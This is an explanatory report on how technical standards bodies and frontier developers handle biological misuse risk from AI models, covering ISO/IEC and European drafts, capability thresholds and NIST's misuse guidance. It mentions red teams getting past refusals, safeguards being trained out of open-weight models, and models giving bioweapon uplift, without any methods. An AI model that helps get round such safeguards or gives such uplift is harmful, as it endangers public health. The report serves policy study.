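# Technical standards for AI risk management and biosecurity

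## What technical standards are, who writes them and what biological risk means here

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance for a product, a test or a way of working. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Standards exist for screw threads, bicycle helmets and medical devices, and since the late 2010s international committees have also written them for artificial intelligence (AI). That work now touches on biology, because some AI models can advise on laboratory problems and others can design proteins and small genomes. Such models could speed up medical research, but they could also help someone cause a disease outbreak, deliberately or accidentally.

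Several AI developers test their own models for this danger and report on it when they release a model, but no international standard gives others an agreed way to check a claim that a model is safe against biological misuse. For bicycle helmets, a standard sets the height of the drop, the shape of the anvil and the maximum deceleration allowed inside the head form, so any competent laboratory can repeat the test. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, lists the standards that its main AI committee has published or is drafting, and in June 2026 none of the titles concerned biological risk.

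### Kinds of document

By convention, standards writers use "shall" for requirements, which a firm must meet before it can claim to follow the standard, and "should" for guidance, which a firm can ignore and still make that claim. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, consists of guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, contains requirements, so an auditor can find that a firm does not meet them.

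A test method is narrower and specifies how a laboratory should take one measurement: what inputs to use, under what conditions, how often, and how to score the result. It need not set a passing score, which regulators or buyers often decide separately. For a language model, a test method might specify a set of questions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the rule for marking the answers.

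A management system standard sets out how an organisation must run a process, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, what records they keep and what they do when something fails. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the rulebook that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), bar such standards from including test methods or performance limits for the organisation's products. A developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, therefore chooses its own criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Two developers could both conform while one accepts a danger that the other would refuse. Under the Directives, revising the standard could not add the product tests or limits that an outsider would want.

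ISO and IEC publish lighter documents than full standards for subjects that are still developing. A technical specification may contain requirements, and competing specifications may coexist. A publicly available specification meets an urgent market need. A committee can write one itself or adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published, but it must convert the document to another type within six years or withdraw it. A technical report contains information but no requirements.

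People outside the standards bodies often use "standards" to refer to guidelines, codes of practice and laws as well. A guideline is advice that one body issues on its own authority. A code of practice is a set of commitments for one industry or technology, such as the European Union's 2025 code for general-purpose AI. Governments often help draft these codes, and firms can choose whether to sign them. A law binds everyone within its scope. In practice the categories overlap, because a standard can become binding when a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

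### Who writes them

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, and the IEC is its counterpart for electrical technology. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, which first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 writes AI standards and guides other ISO and IEC committees that deal with applications of AI. It has grown quickly, and the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) lists 32 published documents, 44 in progress and more than 800 experts.

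Only countries can vote in SC 42. A national body can join as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or as an observer, which may comment and attend. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reported 48 participating members. Firms, universities and campaign groups take part mainly through the committee that forms their country's position. According to IMDA, Singapore's government agency for information and media, one technical committee represents the country in SC 42 and also recommends which AI standards to adopt at home. ISO/IEC 42001 became a Singapore Standard in this way.

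International organisations can obtain liaison status, which carries no vote, but category A liaisons can propose new standards. ISO's list of category A liaisons includes the OECD, the European Commission, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks. Any of them could formally propose a standard on biological risk.

So far nobody has got one onto the programme. The nearest entries are general: guidance on risks in generative AI, which national bodies were reviewing as a committee draft in June 2026, and two technical specifications on testing. One covers red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, and the other covers systems that answer text with text. Singapore proposed the text-to-text specification, which IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents as the first international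 standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Both specifications were at the very start of drafting in June.

Biotechnology has its own ISO committee, TC 276, whose work includes biobanks, analytical methods and the processing of biological data. Much of its output concerns measurement. For example, the list that ISO (2026) circulated for May includes a proposal from a TC 276 subcommittee on how to characterise the contents of the virus shells that carry gene therapies. Neither of SC 42's lists of liaison committees includes TC 276, although SC 42 has access to the papers of an ISO group on genomic data. A standard on AI and biological risk would need expertise from both committees, and they would first have to set up a liaison.

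The equivalent European body is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. According to the ITU, the committee was founded in 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. It writes the standards intended to support the EU's AI Act, under which a firm that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. It also works with SC 42 under an agreement that lets European and international committees develop texts together.

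The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the US seat in ISO and runs SC 42's secretariat, but it leaves the writing of standards to organisations it accredits. One of these, INCITS, handles information technology and assembles the US position for SC 42. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that publishes guidelines, including the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. NIST asks for public comment but decides the text itself, without the ballot of interested parties that a consensus body such as INCITS would hold. Its staff also serve on consensus bodies, and the contact listed for the gene-therapy proposal has a NIST address.

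The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, writes standards for telecommunications and increasingly for AI that runs on networks. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individual engineers and companies, rather than national delegations, write the standards.

### From proposal to publication

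ISO and the IEC used to have partly separate procedures. ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its members that a common set of rules would apply from 5 October 2026. Under those rules, a standard passes through the following stages.

| Stage | What happens | Vote or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee explores the subject and may outline a draft | Lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
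| Proposal | Participating members decide whether to start | 12 weeks as a rule; two-thirds in favour, and at least five members must offer experts (four in small committees) |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | No ballot; the group works until it reaches consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks; the chair judges consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks; two voting tests |
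| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks; the same two tests |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group with a stake in the standard. It does not require unanimity. The chair must hear sustained opponents and try in good faith to satisfy them, but can move on if that fails. An influential group of developers or security agencies could therefore slow a draft at the committee stage but not veto it.

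A minority can block a draft standard at the enquiry and approval ballots. To pass each ballot, a draft needs votes in favour from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than one quarter of all votes cast may be against. Suppose SC 42 has 48 participating members, of which 28 vote yes, 12 vote no and 8 abstain. Abstentions do not count, so 28 of 40 votes, or 70 per cent, are in favour, which meets the two-thirds requirement. National bodies that do not participate in the committee may also vote. If 10 of them vote yes and 1 votes no, 13 of the 51 votes cast are against. The draft fails because that is 25.5 per cent.

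Now suppose that one of the 12 opposing members gave no technical reason for its vote. The rules exclude that vote from the count. Participating members are then 28 to 11 in favour, or about 72 per cent, and 12 of the 50 total votes are against, or 24 per cent, so the draft passes. A minority of countries can therefore stop a standard that most others want, but only if they give technical reasons for opposing it.

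The ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths, and drafting takes most of the remaining time. Until October 2026, committees chose among tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, and most of the proposals on ISO's May list were on the 36-month track. The new rules replace these tracks with a single limit. A project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a full International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. With that extension and two years of preliminary work, a standard could take six years to reach its final vote.

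A technical specification is quicker to approve than a full standard because it can skip the committee and enquiry stages, so its required ballots take 20 weeks in all. Another quick route is for a committee to adopt an outside organisation's text as a publicly available specification. The chair can start the ballot, which lasts eight weeks and needs only a simple majority of participating members. A consortium of AI developers that had already published a common test for biological risk could in principle use this route. The resulting specification would carry less weight than a full standard and expire sooner.

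### Certification and accreditation

Conformity assessment means checking that someone meets a standard. The maker, a customer or an independent body can do the checking. Certification is when an independent body does it and attests to the result in writing. ISO and the IEC write standards but do not issue certificates. Accreditation is when a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, examines the certifiers and confirms that they are competent. Most of this system exists for AI management systems, since ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has published requirements for the bodies that audit them. For AI systems themselves, it is still being developed. SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) backed joint work with ISO's conformity assessment committee on a framework for certification schemes, and 20 months later that framework was a draft at the enquiry stage.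 A developer can obtain a certificate for the way it manages AI, but neither that certificate nor the accreditation behind it would show how much help its model gives to someone who wants to misuse biology.

### Which models and which dangers

Two kinds of AI model are relevant to biological risk. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, can find and combine scientific literature, help plan an experiment, write code and suggest why a procedure failed. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and return structures, sequences or estimates of what a change would do. Examples include AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

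The difference affects almost everything a standard would have to specify. Evaluators test a general-purpose model by checking whether people who use it get further than people who do not. Testing a design tool means finding out whether its designs work, which may require a laboratory. A chat model can decline a request because the user's message states what they want, whereas a design tool may receive only a sequence. Chan and colleagues find that techniques for controlling the behaviour of general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. A standard for biological tools would also have to reach more people. A handful of large companies build the most capable general-purpose models, while an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source, so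 users can run them without permission.

The distinction between general-purpose models and design tools is not clean, though, because general-purpose models increasingly act as agents that operate other software, including design tools. Chan and colleagues mention a case in which Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory experiments confirmed that the designs worked. A standard for either kind of model would have to cover the use of the two together.

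Biological risk includes both biosecurity and biosafety risks. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse, theft or diversion of biological agents, materials and knowledge. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. A model creates a biosecurity problem if it gives sound advice to a criminal, and a biosafety problem if it gives a faulty protocol to an honest student. Answering laboratory questions more accurately usually makes a model safer in terms of biosafety, but greater accuracy on some of the same questions may make it dangerous in terms of biosecurity. A standard for "biological safety" that doesn't specify which of the two it covers could therefore reward the wrong behavior.

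Most discussion of AI and biosecurity is about uplift. Chan and colleagues use the word broadly, for the ability of AI to get complex research done faster and with less human expertise. Testing requires a comparison, so here uplift means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they had before, typically an internet search. Uplift depends heavily on the task. Chan and colleagues report a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest gains on intermediate steps. They also report a 2026 study of eight sets of tasks on a computer, in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. They warn against comparing such figures directly. Uplift also varies with the user. A lone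 amateur mostly gains information, while a well-equipped state programme may gain little in relative terms but still be able to do more with it. A standard that limits uplift therefore needs to specify the task, the users and the basis of comparison.

Developers use judgements of this sort to define capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a threshold could be the point at which a model would give substantial help to someone with only basic training in biology. Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse. Developers can keep hazardous data out of training, as the makers of Evo 2 tried to do with data on viruses that infect humans. They can also train a model to refuse certain requests, check who gets access, and monitor use.

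A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier safety framework is the policy in which its developer publishes thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. These frameworks come closer than any ISO document to giving outsiders a way to check a safety claim, because they specify a level of danger and the consequences of reaching it. However, each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

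### Where the standard should sit

Five views compete on where a standard for biological risk should sit and who should set it.

- Existing AI risk management standards are enough, and organisations should treat biology as one risk among the many that those standards already oblige them to consider. SC 42 and NIST would stay in the lead.
- Frontier models need a dedicated standard with common thresholds and tests, which would turn the developers' separate frameworks into something comparable.
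- Biological design tools need a standard of their own, written with biologists, because rules made for chat models do not fit them.
- The binding standard belongs on DNA synthesis and laboratories, where a design on a screen becomes a physical thing. Its core would be synthesis screening, which means checking orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before a supplier fills the order.
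- Legislatures should set the duties, and standards bodies should fill in the technical detail.

Developers' voluntary commitments run alongside all of these, and some people think that they will do for now.

The choice depends largely on three disputed questions. The first is whether anyone can measure a model's biological capability well enough to standardise the test. If not, a frontier standard would have no sound threshold, and controls on synthesis would look better because they do not depend on knowing what a model can do. The second is whether evaluators can test safeguards against a common measure when attackers change their methods and an open-source tool may have no operator to enforce safeguards. The third is whether standards bodies can work fast enough, and involve the right people, while keeping secret the details that a good test of biological capability would have to contain.

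## The case for relying on general AI risk management standards

On this view, developers can manage biological misuse through the risk process they already have. ISO and the IEC publish a general method for finding a risk, judging how serious it is, reducing it and checking the result. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led comparison that is otherwise critical of the AI standards, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) write that such methods have been used for decades in fields such as medical devices and aviation.

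A single process also suits large developers because the same model may give bad medical advice, leak personal data and help someone plan a dangerous experiment. A safeguard against one of these risks can worsen another. For example, if a model refuses every question about viruses, an honest student may turn to a worse source. Using one process for all these risks lets managers weigh them against each other.

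The process should also remain useful as AI changes. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. A standard written in 2023 around chat assistants could easily have omitted agents that operate biological design tools, but a general instruction to look for new risks and reassess old ones would have covered them.

Auditors already know how to check this kind of process, and developers can reuse much of the work under other schemes. For example, NIST's draft *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) matches the parts of the US AI Risk Management Framework to parts of the international guidance.

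### From ISO 31000 to ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 is ISO's general guideline on managing risk, for any organisation and any type of risk. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 23894, applies it to AI. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice where SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, thought AI needed it. Under many headings it adds nothing, and the developer follows ISO 31000. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), has the same text, and standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt it nationally by August 2024.

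ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. SC 42 warns in a note that other standards count only harm and that the difference often causes confusion. The difference matters for biosecurity because a developer's objectives may include growth, a good reputation and public safety, and the definition does not rank them. SC 42 advises organisations to consider effects on individuals and society, but the organisations decide how much weight to give those effects.

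The process runs as follows.

1. **Context.** The organisation decides which activities to cover and studies their setting, including laws, technology trends and guidelines for the field. SC 42 adds that it should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI.
2. **Risk criteria.** The organisation decides how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It has to settle how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to turn them into a level of risk, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence.
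3. **Identification.** Staff look for risks and describe their sources, the events that could follow and the people who could suffer. An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 lists objectives that a risk might affect, among them accountability, fairness and environmental impact, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*.
4. **Analysis.** Staff estimate the level of each risk from its likelihood and consequences, taking account of uncertainty and of how well existing safeguards work. ISO 31000 recommends combining several techniques when events are highly uncertain.
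5. **Evaluation.** Managers compare the estimates with the criteria. They may do nothing, keep the existing safeguards, order more analysis or decide to treat the risk.
6. **Treatment.** The organisation removes the source of the risk, makes the harm less likely or limits the consequences. It then judges whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable, and adds further measures if it is not.
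7. **Monitoring and review.** Staff watch for changes, record what they find and repeat earlier steps when necessary. SC 42 considers this especially important for AI because systems, customer expectations and laws all change quickly.

Staff should consult people inside and outside the organisation throughout. The term "evaluation" can mislead readers who know AI, because developers use "model evaluations" to mean tests of what a model can do. ISO classes those tests as analysis and uses "evaluation" for the later comparison with the criteria.

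The governing body, usually the board, has the most influence over the outcome. Under the text that CEN-CENELEC adopted, the governing body sets the organisation's overall risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take, and then delegates identifying, assessing and treating risks to management.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 contains the auditable requirements that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 lack. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess AI risks by a defined process, assess how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself, and correct failures. An annex lists controls (measures for dealing with risk), and the organisation must explain in writing which it has applied and which it has left out.

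ISO/IEC 42001 is compatible with the standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), which many technology companies already follow. A developer can implement all three as one system and use ISO/IEC 23894 for risk assessment.

Certification to a general standard could help against some dangers. Suppose that a company plans to test a model's biological skills before release, runs late and quietly drops the test. An auditor who compares the plan with the records should notice the gap and can demand a correction. An auditor can also check whether a named manager approved the release and whether anyone acted when a safeguard failed. However, the company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer would need to check that it includes the model they are buying. An auditor also could not fail a developer for setting itself a high limit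 on acceptable risk.

### The European draft

The EU's AI Act needed something stricter than ISO/IEC 23894, and CEN-CENELEC's AI committee has drafted its own standard. *AI Risk Management* (2026), also called prEN 18228, follows the tradition of product safety and defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It covers danger to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure that could affect these. It excludes risks to the organisation itself.

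A disease outbreak is a danger to health. The draft also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which, according to a note, can be intentional or unintentional. A provider therefore could not ignore criminal misuse merely because its terms of use forbid it. It might still argue that a particular misuse was unforeseeable, but a company whose own safety framework names biological weapons would struggle to do so.

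The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex covers the evidence behind the criteria. Providers must also consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. In medical devices, this requirement would rule out many weak choices. But many tests of AI models' biological skills are still research, so there is less accepted practice to hold providers to.

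The draft also starts from an AI system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on such a model could state a purpose and assess it, while the developer of the underlying model would have to guess at thousands of uses.

CEN sent the draft to its members for enquiry in May 2026, and BSI published the UK version, *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026), on 7 May. The text could change after the enquiry. Following it will not bring a presumption of conformity until the members approve a final version and the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

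### An example: one model, two acceptable answers

Suppose a developer called Larch has trained a language model that is good at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Larch tests it on harmless tasks with people who have no laboratory training. Those with only an internet search get 20 per cent of the tasks right, those with an older model that is free to download get 31 per cent, and those with Larch's model get 35 per cent. Larch then follows ISO/IEC 23894 from start to finish. The table shows a decision that Larch makes at each step and another that the guidance would equally allow.

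| Step | Larch's decision | Another permitted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Cover its own chat service | Also cover other firms' products that use the model, including agents that run design tools |
| Risk criteria | Allow novices to gain at most 10 percentage points | Allow 5 points or 20, or limit the expected number of deaths |
| Identification | Consider misuse by a lone novice | Also consider trained teams, and accidents caused by faulty advice |
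| Analysis | Rely on one trial with novices | Add tests by expert biologists and estimates from security specialists |
| Evaluation | Compare the model with an internet search | Compare it with the older free model |
| Treatment | Add refusals, and accept them if testers get past 3 times in 100 | Require a lower rate, or more determined testers |
| Review | Reassess every six months | Reassess whenever the model gains a new tool |

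Whether Larch can release the model depends on the comparison used. The model adds 15 percentage points compared with an internet search, which is over the limit of 10, but only 4 compared with the older free model. Both comparisons are defensible. The first shows how much AI as a whole has changed what a novice can do, and the second shows how much this release would add to what is already available. But if every developer uses the latest free model as its baseline, each can release a slightly more capable one, and novices could eventually become far more capable without any single release exceeding the limit.

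Suppose Larch had instead set a limit of one expected death per year. It would then have to estimate how likely its model is to contribute to an outbreak, which a test score of 35 per cent does not measure. Say an outbreak would kill 100,000 people. If Larch's security analysts put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year and Larch cannot release the model. At 1 in 1,000,000, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year and it can. ISO 31000 recommends that organisations take account of the limits of their information, so Larch should record the disagreement, but it still chooses which estimate to use.

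SC 42's advice narrows some of these choices. For example, SC 42 advises developers to keep track of further uses of their systems, which counts against looking only at the chat service, though it accepts that contracts and intellectual property can limit such tracking. Larch could still release its model while a competitor with identical test results withheld its own, and an auditor could certify both developers under ISO/IEC 42001.

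### The Oxford-led comparison and the defenders' reply

Ziosi and colleagues compared ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related safety standards with the 2025 frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They found the standards rigorous about responsibilities, criteria, uncertainty and records, but too abstract to settle many of the questions frontier developers face. They also found that the AI standards were written for systems with a particular application, before general-purpose models became common. SC 42's shared vocabulary, published in 2022, supports this second finding, because definitions of "generative AI" and "AI model" were proposed for it only in a draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025).

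The developers' frameworks are more specific. Meta's framework links risk levels to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it. Anthropic's attaches safeguards to each capability threshold. Anthropic and Microsoft both start with an initial assessment whose result can trigger a deeper one, which saves effort when there are many dangers to cover. The comparison found no mention of this practice in the general safety guidance it examined. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. AI risk standards rarely include measures such as filtering for misuse or releasing a model in stages.

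However, the frameworks seldom define risk or explain their choice of thresholds. They also rarely show how test results translate into likelihood and severity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the top level for biology represents as much danger as the top level for cyberattacks. OpenAI is unusual in stating in its framework that it considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Anthropic says it loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which explains why it uses levels but not why a given AI capability belongs at a particular one.

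The comparison covers only what the five companies had published, and they may justify their thresholds in internal documents. Ziosi and colleagues also mostly set aside ISO/IEC 42001, so they did not examine how much an audited management system would help.

Defenders of the general standards can accept most of these findings without giving up their position. A process that fits every hazard has to be abstract, and the details belong in companion documents and in each developer's own criteria. A frontier safety framework fits into the ISO process quite easily, with capability thresholds serving as risk criteria, model evaluations as analysis and safeguards as treatment. A developer that did this properly would have to define risk, justify its thresholds and state its uncertainties, which is what Ziosi and colleagues found missing. They too recommend combining the two approaches, but through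 future standards for frontier AI.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, shows how such an arrangement can work. It adds rules that a general standard would not contain. For example, a manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically assess how the differences between the two devices could affect safety. AI developers also rely on results from similar models, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell from the frameworks whether developers make the same check.

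The reply is less convincing about how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues cite guidance from the US aviation regulator that limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Aircraft makers can use a general risk process because the regulator has told them what result it must reach, and because they can estimate failure rates from parts that have flown for years. Biological misuse of AI has no agreed limit and no comparable record of failures.

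### Whether SC 42's documents mention biological misuse

The defenders' reply also depends on companion documents to supply the biological detail, and SC 42 has produced very little of it. The clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 on principles, framework and context do not mention biology. The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a specification on testing text systems, lists hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and data leaks.

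The exception is the guidance on generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, which the Chinese national body proposed in April 2024. The proposal, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists first the risk that easy access to knowledge will help malicious people cause harm without specialised training. It gives "CBRN knowledge" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example. The proposal also shares part of the Oxford-led criticism. It says that ISO/IEC 23894 lacks objectives and risk sources for generative AI, as well as detail on consequences and likelihood, and that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks controls for it.

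An outline from June 2024 includes the objective of "no catastrophic threat" to people, society or the environment from generated knowledge. It mentions lower barriers to CBRN information but does not treat biology separately. The requirement that "generated knowledge shall fully consider" its influence on society is oddly worded, because it assigns the duty to the knowledge rather than to any developer. The sections on assessing the consequences and likelihood of a catastrophic threat, and the clauses on treatment and controls, contain no text.

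The outline assigns responsibility for malicious users mainly to the companies that offer a service, on the grounds that such users are hard to manage at the level of the model. That is reasonable for a chat assistant but would do little about misuse of a model that people download and run themselves.

SC 42's members voted on the project between October 2024 and January 2025 (ISO/IEC, *New Work Item Proposal*, 2024), and ISO now lists it as a committee draft. The drafters may have filled the empty clauses and changed the CBRN wording since the outline. The project's scope is still limited to guidance, so even a detailed clause on biological misuse would not bind developers.

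## The case for a dedicated standard for frontier models

Supporters of a dedicated standard object that general standards let each developer decide how much risk to accept. Under ISO/IEC 23894, Larch could release its model while a competitor with identical test results held back. This is tolerable for most risks, because a company that accepts too much danger sees complaints, accidents or lawsuits and tightens its limits. With a disease outbreak, that correction may come too late. The outbreak could spread for weeks before investigators linked it to a model, and the developer could not undo it.

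On this view, someone has to set the limit and the response to exceeding it before test results arrive. A manager who gets a worrying result a week before launch can find a reason to prefer a different baseline or discount the test. A shared limit would also keep cautious developers from losing customers to careless ones.

Some releases also cannot be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own service can tighten filters, block users or shut the service down. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer loses all these options once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can then copy the model and train its safeguards away. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

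The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepts much of this argument. It argues that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it responded to NIST's outline of a general AI testing standard by asking for separate, detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose models. A dedicated standard could also make government decisions more predictable. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria, and it wants federal minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks.

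### The threshold that developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes four kinds of threshold that developers could set. The paper uses "biosafety" for what is mostly biosecurity. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm. It addresses the danger most directly, but nobody can estimate those quantities reliably. A compute threshold limits the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, and an outcome-based threshold by how much the model would contribute to a specified attack. Most developers use capability thresholds for biology.

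The Forum found that its members' frameworks, as of May 2025, contained variations on one threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. The members had not agreed on what "significantly" means or which resources to compare against. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was public. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, while Amazon's can include recently released free models, so the same model could be over OpenAI's threshold and under Amazon's.

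Developers' descriptions of the attacker are just as vague. Zhang compared the policies of twelve developers as of April 2026 and found terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with no explanation. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. Magic, a small developer, was unusually precise, but only about cyberattacks. It specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. A common standard would have to describe biological attackers at least as precisely.

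### INCITS 594202x

Work on a standard of this kind has begun in the United States. On 16 June 2026, ANSI published *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, which invited people to join the INCITS 594202x project, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The "202x" is a placeholder for the year of publication. The project covers the full cycle of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and ANSI gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of the dangers it should address. Biological design tools appear to fall outside it unless a general-purpose system operates them.

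Industry, government, universities and civil society can all take part. Rohit Israni, who runs the company CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, endorsed the project in the announcement. ANSI chose him to moderate a July session on the project with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

In June the project was still recruiting, and ANSI announced neither a draft nor a timetable. The word "framework" in its name could mean common thresholds or just another process whose details each developer decides. Only common thresholds would address the complaint about ISO/IEC 23894.

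INCITS 594202x is a national project, so other countries' standards bodies have no vote on it, and the result would be a voluntary US standard. INCITS also assembles the US position for SC 42, which provides a route to ISO, although ANSI did not announce one. The United States could propose the finished text as a full international standard or ask SC 42 to adopt it as a publicly available specification, which would involve a quicker and easier vote.

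China would have a vote in either case. It has already put CBRN knowledge on SC 42's agenda through its proposal on generative AI, so it might support work on the subject but oppose an American text. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes several possible groupings for setting frontier standards, including one built around the United States and China and another with SC 42's broad membership. These could work in parallel, so a smaller group could agree on thresholds before SC 42 took them up.

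### NIST AI 800-1, practice by practice

The most detailed official text on the subject is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1. The US AI Safety Institute, a NIST unit since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote it as voluntary guidelines. It defines dual-use foundation models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to be. The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices.

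1. Identify potential misuse. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use (practice 1.1). It writes threat profiles, each with an attacker, the chain of tasks leading to harm and the tasks that the model could help with (1.2). It then estimates the likelihood and impact of each, counting only the risk that the model adds to existing tools (1.3).
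2. Plan. The developer matches safeguards to the abilities it expects (2.1) and sets aside the staff and time to put them in place, with steps to take if they prove inadequate (2.2).
3. Protect the model. The developer assesses what a thief or a malicious employee could do with the model (3.1) and secures it accordingly (3.2). If safety depends on keeping the model secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough.
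4. Measure. The developer tests dangerous abilities during and after training, trying to get the best performance the model can give (4.1). A red team with enough time and expertise tries to get past the safeguards (4.2).
5. Mitigate. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk (5.1), estimates what risk remains (5.2), and changes or delays the release if it cannot manage that risk (5.3).
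6. Monitor. The developer watches for misuse (6.1), prepares to respond to it (6.2) and gives people a way to report it (6.3). It promises not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith (6.4) and pays people who find flaws (6.5).
7. Disclose. The developer publishes regular reports on its risk management (7.1), shares further details with other firms (7.2) and reports incidents of misuse (7.3).

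These practices are more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 23894, particularly on red teams. NIST recommends giving the team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have, and easier tasks if it has less time than an attacker would. Under practice 5.3, NIST also suggests a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer measures and the risk it will accept, because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain risks.

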